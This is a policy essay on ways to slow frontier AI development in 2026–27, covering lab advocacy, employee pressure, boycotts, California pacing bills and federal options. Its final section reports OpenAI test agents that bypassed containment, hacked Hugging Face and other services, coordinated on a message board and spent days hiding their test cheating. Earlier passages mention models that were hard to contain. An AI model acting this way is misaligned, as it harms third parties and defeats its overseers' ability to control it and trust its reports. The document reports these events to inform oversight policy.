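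A high enough probability of a short timeline can outweigh the difference in value. If someone gives 2027 a 35% chance and, for simplicity, assigns the rest to 2035, they need to be roughly 2.4 to 2.9 times as effective at reducing risk on the short timeline to prefer working on it. At 65%, they can prefer it even if they are somewhat less effective there. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 at 35% to 65%, so the choice is close for many people who follow these forecasts. It also depends on guesswork, since Forethought admits that it could have put the short timeline ahead if it had made its estimates on a different day.

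### When to reconsider

A person who changes careers because of a forecast should decide in advance what would change their mind. Valentine proposed one such test, which was to reconsider the focus on doom if the situation in 2028 is "basically" like that of 2025. Valentine didn't ask anyone to drop that focus immediately, and admitted that "basically" was hard to define.

habryka, replying to Valentine, objected that the date was wrong. Most people habryka knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the likeliest period, so an uneventful 2028 would tell them little. This was a good objection in 2025, but it doesn't protect Jurkovic's current forecast. If people were still doing most AI research at the start of 2028, and nobody had slowed it down, he should move his dates later.

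That wouldn't be a reason to stop worrying about AI. Progress at Anthropic has already changed pace since 2025, so it would be surprising if 2028 felt just like 2025. A more useful test is whether AI research has kept accelerating. If METR or another outside group found in late 2027 that the pace was still about double, the case for treating the next few months as decisive would be much weaker, and slower projects would look better again.

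Campaigners also risk their reputation. Ord warns that people hear a median as a date and start complaining once it has passed. If a campaign tells legislators that superintelligence is coming in early 2028, and that date is a median, there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will come later and the campaign may lose their trust. It could avoid this by saying that the chance of superintelligence by then is high enough to act on.

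### Where to live in 2027 and 2028

Jurkovic has applied the same reasoning to where people should live. He often meets people who don't want to move to the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington, DC, and he tells them to think of it as a work trip of a few years. He argues that the highest-stakes period in history might fall in 2027 and 2028, and that people could have much more influence on it if they were nearby. Several leading AI companies are based in the Bay Area, and Washington would matter most if the federal government acted.

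He gives three reasons why someone might not go. A person willing to spend only a year or two there might want to wait until they are more confident that the crisis is near. Someone who thinks they are very likely to die within a year might prefer to spend that time with the people they love. A few people might dislike these places so much that they would get less done there, although he finds this hard to imagine.

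Waiting until the timing is clear might not work. Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to go away until the events arrive, and by then a newcomer would have no time to make contacts. Moving is also easier to reverse than changing careers. If the crisis doesn't come in 2028, the person can go home, having lost some money and some time with friends. Moving is therefore a reasonable bet even for someone who thinks Jurkovic's dates are too early, as long as they have useful work to do when they get there.

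## Persuading the AI companies to slow down

Lab advocacy, Jurkovic's option for slowing the AI companies without government involvement, has the big advantage of speed. Legislators have to draft, amend and pass a bill, which companies can then fight in court, but a chief executive can stop a training run on the day they decide to.

The drawback is that nobody can force the chief executive to slow down. Advocates can only change what a company's leaders believe or the consequences they face for refusing. Employees can threaten to leave, which works if they are hard to replace and agree on what they want. Customers can stop buying, but this matters only if a great many do. Protesters can embarrass a company if the press and the company's staff notice. Companies can also agree to slow down together, but they need a legal way to make the agreement and a way to check that the others are keeping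 to it.

### Employees

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes one kind of staff pressure on AI companies. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider process, in which companies pull each other toward better behaviour, a "Race to the Top".

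Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may overstate how much they care about the practice. Advocates could still use it if sought-after researchers turned down any company that won't pace and told it why. But while a company can adopt many responsible practices without falling behind, a long halt might harm it more than losing some recruits would.

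Employees have also organized across companies. The July statement on pacing had 1,171 signatories when akrolsmir last updated the count, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government for help but asked nothing of their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like companies to start designing ways to pace voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Lab advocates would have to persuade many more signatories to make that demand of their own companies.

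Staff opinion seems to have hardened since then. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean dozens or thousands, so their leverage is hard to judge.

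Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would do little to slow AI research, because the companies' own researchers would still have the models.

#### Leaving or staying

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. On 8 October, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded staff to quit too.

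A researcher who leaves stops contributing to the race and can speak freely. Coxon's resignation drew a surge of public attention to AI risk, and Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later. But the tenth resignation will probably get less attention than the first, and the company can replace those who leave with people who worry less.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed at the company although he puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. People in such jobs can object to decisions before the company carries them out. Jurkovic's plan also relies on insiders to cooperate with outside assessors, and people who resign can no longer do this.

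With a deadline of 6 to 12 months, whether an employee should stay at an AI company depends on their job. Someone who mainly makes models more capable has a strong reason to leave or change teams. Someone who can give outside investigators access, or would notice if the company broke a promise to slow down, is probably more useful inside. A large group could also announce that it will leave unless the company meets a specific condition. Its members would keep their influence for now, and the company would risk losing them if it refused.

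### QuitGPT and Stop the AI Race

Jurkovic advises people considering advocacy to talk to the leaders of two existing groups, QuitGPT and Stop the AI Race. The groups have quite different goals.

QuitGPT is a boycott of OpenAI over its leaders' political donations and its government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign surged after OpenAI agreed to deploy its models in classified US military networks. By early March 2026 it claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but Farrant (2026) notes that this count included people who had only shared a boycott message or signed up on the website.

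In *Raving Against the Machine*, the organizers claim four and a half million members and estimate that they directly caused over 200,000 subscription cancellations. At $20 a month each, those cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, less than 0.2% of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The organizers also credit public pressure with getting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to admit to his staff that he had mishandled the military deal.

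Boycotting one company is a poor way to slow the whole field, since a customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude is still paying a frontier developer. A boycott could help if organizers tied it to pacing, for example by targeting whichever company refused to slow down. QuitGPT has instead expanded into electoral politics. Its *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to refuse money from a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and lists a coalition of more than 50 grassroots organizations. The coalition's members might support a pause, but somebody would first have to persuade them to campaign for one.

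Stop the AI Race already campaigns for a pause. On its event page, the group makes a single demand, that the head of every AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other company does the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined one of its marches because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, according to the group's announcement quoted by SFist (2026).

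The condition makes the demand easy to accept and evade, because a chief executive who agrees doesn't have to do anything until every rival has stopped. In the version Sloan quotes, that means every major company in the world, so a single holdout, in China or anywhere else, would release all the others. Michaël Trazzi, who organizes the protests, addresses a related problem by insisting on commitments, since a chief executive who merely "expects" to slow down has promised nothing.

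The protests have been small. Nearly 200 people, including members of QuitGPT, came to one in March, according to Futurism. Hundreds marched to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*), but only about two dozen came to a rally in September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). AI researchers were among those who protested at Anthropic on the day it went public (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). These researchers may have more influence than one would expect from their numbers, since Anthropic's staff are more likely to know them and take them seriously.

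Protest movements also risk someone turning violent. In April, a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home, and Fortune (2026) reported that he had been active on the chat server of another group, Pause AI. Pause AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, but the group still came under scrutiny. A campaign that depends on employees' sympathy could lose much of that sympathy after an attack on their colleagues.

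### What the companies have done so far

In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's view that democratic governments rather than companies acting alone must set the rules.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of development, and the US to seek coordination with China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed him within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose AI company had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Hassabis called the direction correct but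 said the details needed work.

Berkowitz suggests the companies may have seen this as their only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms someone else would set. Members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and the midterm elections were weeks away. If he is right, the September statements are good evidence that companies respond to pressure, but weaker evidence that they would respond to it without the threat of government action. Lab advocates may therefore depend on the lobbyists more than the phrase "without government involvement" implies.

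On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

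A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another commenter thought an insider would expose a fake pause. A third, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Depending on how many moved, that could slow Anthropic more than delaying one training run would.

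### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effects. Lifland (2026) gives the results as medians of wide distributions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The table also includes the longer waiting period that Amodei proposes for legislation.

| Measure | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
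|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland gives a median of 2 to 3 days for how long the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Halting all research for six weeks would postpone them by about six weeks, so the pretraining delay achieves only 5–7% of that. The effect is small because research and development continue. Researchers can still test ideas on smaller models, with help from the AI they already have, and apply what they learn when the big run starts.

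Waiting periods do more because they slow the loop by keeping each new model out of the research that produces the next one. But the 60–90 day estimate is generous because it depends on the wait applying to every small improvement. And if only Anthropic waits, a rival could reach the same capabilities without the delay.

Aggressive pacing must mean a much larger slowdown than a delay of three days or even four weeks. In the growth model from the worked example, superintelligence takes about 15 months. If companies halved the pace of progress throughout, it would take about 15 months longer.

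Amodei also considers pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Still, the 14-day wait gives Anthropic practice with a method it could extend to 60 days, and advocates inside the company could reasonably ask for that next.

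### Competition

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could realistically slow down alone. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also expects competing incentives to get in the way. Anthropic's record supports this. Its policy once required it to pause training if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, but PC Gamer reported that version 3.0 dropped this commitment.

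Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. This limit is real, but Anthropic is far from reaching it. If the lead is six months, a four-week delay uses about 15% of it. A 60–90 day delay would use most of it, and anything longer would need China's cooperation or a way to slow Chinese developers too.

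Competition between American companies is the more immediate problem, because they are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. RogerDearnaley uses rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% if one of its rivals does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

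This is a good argument against stopping for ever, but a company can also stop temporarily. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company halt its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't follow. Irving was replying to Scott Alexander's post *Against SURA*, which he thinks attacks a much cruder kind of pause.

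Irving's version greatly lowers the chance of others following that Anthropic would need to justify a pause. Suppose a pause by everyone would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. If a failed attempt meant falling to 60%, Anthropic should pause only if it saw at least a 57% chance that the others would follow. If it could resume after a short trial and lose only two points, a 12% chance would be enough. The 95% and the two points are guesses, and a trial short enough to limit the loss to two points might be too short for rivals to respond.

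Irving also doubts that a conditional promise, like the one Stop the AI Race demands, is always easier to get than an actual pause. A company that makes such a promise has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects. Advocates therefore have good reason to ask for a short unilateral pause as well as a conditional promise.

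David Sacks, a former Trump official, opposes a slowdown and warns that it would let adversaries catch up, but he doesn't accept competition as an excuse for the companies. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their statements were a bid for regulations that favour them. Advocates could quote him when a company says it supports pacing but has to wait for a law.

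### Investors

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public on 19 November at a price that made sense only if the company kept growing fast. Shareholders will want revenue from new models, and many employees now own stock whose price depends on that growth. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

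The law gives Anthropic more room to pause than most listed companies have. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A shareholder would probably struggle to win a lawsuit over a pause that the directors had considered carefully. But the law doesn't require them to pause, so it is little help to anyone trying to force them.

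Investors don't seem to have minded the November measures much. According to Fortune, Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above their offer price on 4 December, four days after Amodei announced the delay. But the delay was too small to show much about how investors would react to a six-month halt. Being listed may also make Anthropic's promises somewhat more credible, since a company that misleads investors about its training plans risks being sued.

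### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. US antitrust law restricts agreements that limit competition, and customers could argue that a joint slowdown deprives them of better products. Companies that do the same thing at the same time don't break that law unless they agreed to do it.

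Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Both an exemption and guidance would involve the government, so a formal agreement between companies fits Jurkovic's definition of lab advocacy poorly.

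The suit could also make executives more cautious about publicly endorsing each other's proposals, as they did in September. A joint agreement to halt carries the most legal risk of their options. Public promises to pause if every rival does the same carry less, but plaintiffs could present them as an invitation to agree. A company would be in the strongest position if it paused on its own for safety reasons, as Irving suggests, without arranging beforehand for its rivals to follow.

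## Seeking a pause through California law

Jurkovic wants California to pass a law that makes AI companies slow down, or issue an executive order with the same effect, within 6 to 12 months. Unlike a chief executive's promise, which they can withdraw, a law binds every company it covers, including those that don't want to slow down. Several of the leading companies are based in California. The state has also passed more bills to regulate AI than any other, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

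Moses was surprised to read in Jurkovic's essay that only about 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California. If that is right, one newcomer adds almost 7% to the workforce. Moses could name only two groups, Encode and Fathom, that focus on extreme risks and have people working on state policy. The count may be somewhat low, though. A few days later, Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quoted supporters from several other groups, although some may have no staff working on state bills. Even 30 people would be very few for a law that could change how the leading companies do research.

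### What the law requires now

California's main law on frontier AI is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025. The Legislature summarizes it as requiring large developers to write, follow and publish a framework for managing the risks of their models, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) adds that companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, and that the law protects whistleblowers.

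The part about internal use matters because companies do their AI research with models the public doesn't have yet. But under SB 53, the state only learns about a danger and gets no power to stop it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies and lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

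Two newer laws deal with AI auditors, but neither makes audits compulsory. SB 813 lets the state approve organisations to check AI systems for safety, and the criteria for approving them are due on 1 May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to implement the audit laws faster and to recommend stronger rules. The ideas they were told to study included a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the kill switch idea came from a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

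### The November recommendations

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November, five days after Jurkovic's essay. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes it. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also have to report more incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. The state would gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, to order a shutdown.

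The shutdown power is for emergencies. According to Johnson, it would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so it would not slow a company whose models seem to be under control.

The cap is much closer to what Jurkovic wants, but the report proposes only that the state be able to impose one once automated AI research creates a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a grassroots campaign's appeal to the governor, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but it proposes only the authority to restrict it later.

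That condition could delay a cap for a long time. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. A state that followed METR's assessment would have had no reason to cap those models, even though the acceleration that worries Jurkovic was already under way.

The definition of recursive self-improvement could delay the cap further. The governor's office describes it as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input", but people were still directing the research at Anthropic in October. If a law used that definition, companies could automate nearly all of their research before the cap applied to them.

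### The December bills

The new legislative session began on 7 December. That day, KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported on a package of bills that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans.

The package may overlap with the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the same day. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the act would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs could devote to recursive self-improvement, and would make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and could adjust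 them. Companies would report each month on how they divide their computing power between safety and capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports.

Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* uses the word "pacing", as AI company employees did in their statement in the summer. The bill is the closest any California official has come to Jurkovic's proposal, and it was introduced less than a month after his essay. The advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring it alongside Bonta, so newcomers can join an existing campaign.

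### How much would the measures slow AI down?

Raemon, a commenter on Moses's post, was not very interested in safety requirements. Raemon wrote that the next few AI systems won't be unsafe, so what matters is slowing down training and delaying the takeoff. Raemon thought safety requirements would probably be "more like a speedbump than a real delay".

This is a good objection to rules about releasing models. A company whose model failed a safety test could keep it off the market and still use it to build the next one. Requiring a model to pass a test before the company's own researchers can use it would do more, since the test would work like a waiting period. Raemon wrote before the recommendations and Becker's bill came out, and the bill's two main limits apply directly to the research.

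The AI Futures Project's generous estimate is that the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei proposes would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months.

Cotra's assumptions give a rough idea of what the compute limit could do. They imply that better methods supply three quarters of Anthropic's current pace, which is double the old one. To return to the old pace, the contribution from methods would have to fall to a third of its present level. In her model, that contribution scales with the square root of experiment compute, so experiment compute would have to fall to a ninth. If the limit also reduced the AI agents' labour by the same proportion, cutting both to a third would be enough.

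| Experiment compute allowed | Overall pace if AI labour is unchanged | Overall pace if AI labour falls in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 | 2 |
| Half | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| A third | 1.37 | 1 |
| A ninth | 1 | 0.67 |

A cap could therefore amount to aggressive pacing only if it were severe, because a limit that kept companies near their current share would do little.

A limit on the share of compute also weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company doubles its compute, it can do as much research as before with half the share. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown so fast that this could happen quickly. The quarterly reviews would let the state tighten the limit in response, if it were willing. A limit on the absolute amount of compute would not need tightening so often.

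Companies would also dispute which work the law covers. An experiment on a new training method might improve both this year's product and next year's model. Unless the law specifies how to classify such work, a company could comply mainly by relabelling it.

### The calendar

Jurkovic's 6-to-12-month period ends between mid-May and mid-November 2027. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, which is too late by his estimate and close to his median date for superintelligence. Moses lists several faster routes, and a special session of the legislature is another.

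| Route | Who has to approve it | When it could take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Majority of each house and the governor | 1 January 2028 |
| Bill with an urgency clause | Two thirds of each house and the governor | On signing, from early 2027 |
| Bill passed in a special session | Majority of each house and the governor, who also has to call the session | 91st day after the session ends |
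| Bill tied to the state budget | Majority of each house and the governor | On signing, probably in summer 2027 |
| Executive order | The governor | At once, but within existing legal powers |
| Ballot initiative | Majority of voters | After the November 2028 election |

An urgency clause is a statement in the bill that the state needs the law immediately. The two-thirds threshold is 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 members of the Assembly. Democrats held more seats than that in the session that ended in 2026, so the bill could pass, but a few Democrats who worry about jobs or tax revenue could block it. SB 53 passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0, but that is weak evidence about support for a cap, because it is much easier to ask companies to publish their plans than to stop them from carrying them out.

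A special session avoids the need for a two-thirds vote. If one ended on 31 January, its laws would take effect on 2 May, just before even the shorter version of Jurkovic's deadline. AI Special Session wants Newsom to call one before he leaves office in January and wants lawmakers to cap automated research immediately. In late November, Newsom said he was "ready to go" but wanted the legislature's leaders to agree first, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). He had less than six weeks left in office, but his successor could also call a session.

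A budget bill is another way to pass a law by simple majority with immediate effect, and California legislators often use budget bills to make policy. The bill must include some spending related to the budget, and paying for inspectors could easily meet that requirement. Companies could still ask a court whether a limit on their research belongs in a budget bill.

An executive order is the fastest option and probably the weakest. A governor can tell state agencies what to do but usually needs a statute to place new duties on private companies. A declared emergency gives the governor much wider powers, which Newsom used to close businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecast of superintelligence would be a weak basis for declaring an emergency, but the governor would have a far stronger case if an AI system had just shut down a hospital network.

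Executive orders can still save time. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that Newsom planned one to let agencies start work on new AI rules before the legislature had passed them. This could matter a lot, because a law that takes effect in May has little force if the state hasn't hired anyone to read the monthly reports or approved anyone to check them. The criteria for SB 813's auditors are not due until that month.

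A ballot initiative would come far too late, because the next regular election for such measures is in November 2028. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed initiative that would have created a commission that could delay expansions of AI capability "in limited circumstances".

The urgency clause and the special session fit Jurkovic's deadline best, and the budget is a reasonable fallback. All three routes need the next governor's support, unless Newsom manages to get a pause enacted in his last weeks in office.

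### The change of governor

Xavier Becerra takes over as governor on 4 January 2027. In September, LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent would commit to the guidelines Newsom had just laid out. Becerra has taken a firmer position since he won. Newsroom America reports that he has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January and said companies should not grade their own safety.

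He was talking about verification, and he could keep that promise without slowing anyone down. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Xavier Becerra's campaign, promised firm guardrails against real harms, including those from AI operating beyond human oversight, but also favored giving industry a say. Becerra will probably find compulsory testing easier to support than a steep limit on research. Lobbyists therefore have the most to gain from working on the details that would make a safety law slow AI development, such as the size of the cap and whether it applies from the first day.

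Newsom has his own reasons to act. Many people expect him to run for president, and he presents California's plan as a contrast with President Trump's policy of leaving AI to the companies. His record shows that politicians can change their positions greatly on this issue. He vetoed a kill switch in 2024 and was promoting one in Washington in November 2026, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies.

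### Would the companies leave?

A company that disliked a pause could move its headquarters and staff to another state, or stop offering its models to Californians. Jurkovic thinks these steps would be extremely damaging to the company. If employees suddenly couldn't do AI research in California, he writes, the company would probably lose months of progress and many of its staff. If it stopped serving the state, it would lose a substantial share of its customers and plausibly suffer a public relations disaster.

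This is a good reply for a short pause. Suppose moving would set a company back four months. It would have no reason to move to escape a three-month pause. If it moved to escape a year-long pause, the law would still have delayed it by four months, but that would be about the most California could achieve, however long the pause in the law. If the company left, the state would also permanently lose most of its influence over it, and the company might end up somewhere with looser rules.

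Some companies could leave California more easily than others. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, has its headquarters in Texas, so both could move people to existing sites. If OpenAI and Anthropic had the most to lose, a pause might hurt them and help their rivals. The law would not apply to developers in China.

A company could escape a law that covers only research done in California by moving the research elsewhere. If the law covers any company that sells AI services in California, the company would also have to give up that market. States can sometimes regulate this way. In 2023, the US Supreme Court let California keep a ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very small enclosures, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. A limit on internal research is harder to defend as a regulation of sales, because the model that a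 company uses to build its successor may never go on sale in California. A law that covered both research and sales would be harder to escape, but it would also give companies more to challenge in court.

### Federal challenges

The federal government could stop a California pause even if every company stayed. Congress can override state laws with a federal one, which is called pre-emption. It came close to doing this for AI in 2025, when a large budget bill contained a moratorium on state AI laws. Congress removed the moratorium from the bill, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported. By September, the idea was under consideration again, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025).

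The Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws, and Moses expects it to resist any binding safety requirement. To get a law struck down, the department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the constitution, for instance because it interferes too much with trade between states. A cap on research at companies that serve the whole country would be an obvious target.

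The department might not need to win the case. If the law took effect in May 2027 and a judge suspended it in June while the case went on, the suspension could easily outlast Jurkovic's 12 months. Lawmakers can limit the damage by writing the cap, the waiting period and the reporting rules so that each stays in force if a court blocks the others.

The law's effect would also depend on whether the companies supported it, because a company that did could keep to its limits even while a court had suspended it. Moses thinks a well-written law could very likely win the labs' support, and Amodei already wants a waiting period written into law. The companies are less likely to support a cap severe enough to halve their pace, so the strongest version of the law would probably also be the easiest to stall.

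California can also act without a new law. Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor tests in which its models broke into Hugging Face and other systems. The suit could force OpenAI to test its models more carefully, but only a remarkable ruling would slow the company's research much, and that ruling would apply only to OpenAI.

### The campaign for 23,552 calls

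*We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) proposes that people phone their state legislators to get the November recommendations passed. The targets start at 50 calls by 1 December and rise to 203 by 1 January, 818 by 1 February and 23,552 by 1 May.

The post takes the final number from a model of messaging campaigns that a user called mdickens wrote in Squiggle, a programming language for working with uncertain estimates. The post describes 23,552 calls, about one for every 1,700 residents, as "most likely enough" to pass a law in a state of about 40 million people.

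The target is given to five digits, which is far more precision than anyone could have. Population is also only a rough guide to how many calls a campaign needs. A legislator's staff are more likely to compare the calls with the number they normally get and the number from the other side. Spread evenly over California's 120 legislators, the target is 196 calls each. That might be a lot for a bill nobody else has noticed, but it would be far less impressive for one that the largest technology companies cared about.

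The schedule is a bigger problem. Almost 60% of the calls would come in April. If Newsom called a special session before leaving office, the campaign would have made fewer than two calls per legislator by then. It would do better by a spring vote on a bill with an urgency clause, but the number of calls would still need to more than triple in both February and March.

The calls take little time, though. AI Special Session estimates that three take about five minutes, so 23,552 would take around 650 hours, or four months of one person's full-time work. They could be worthwhile even if they raised a bill's chances only slightly. The callers' request matters as much as their number. If the legislature passed the November recommendations as written, research could continue at full speed until state officials decided that the risk was high enough, so callers who want a slowdown in 2027 should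 ask for a cap that starts immediately.

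## Seeking federal action after a serious incident

A federal law could slow every American developer at once, and no company could avoid it by moving from San Francisco to Texas. But Jurkovic recommends pressing Congress or the Trump administration to respond with a pause or aggressive pacing only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face incident happens within six months of his essay, by mid-May 2027.

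Congress's record helps explain why the essay would seek federal action after a serious incident. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed over the years. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on developing AI and safeguards for it, and Congress has done little in response.

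### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. Agents running on an internal research model did most of this. They were looking for answers to problems in the tests that they could not solve, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

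Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face, and the agents spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the tests.

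The direct harm was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models, reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to the police. OpenAI later found that its agents had breached four other services.

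OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model's weights, delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs and strengthened its monitoring. In August, one of its engineers told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). The incident slowed one company a little within weeks, without any new law, so advocates should have demands ready for the companies as well as for Congress when the next incident happens.

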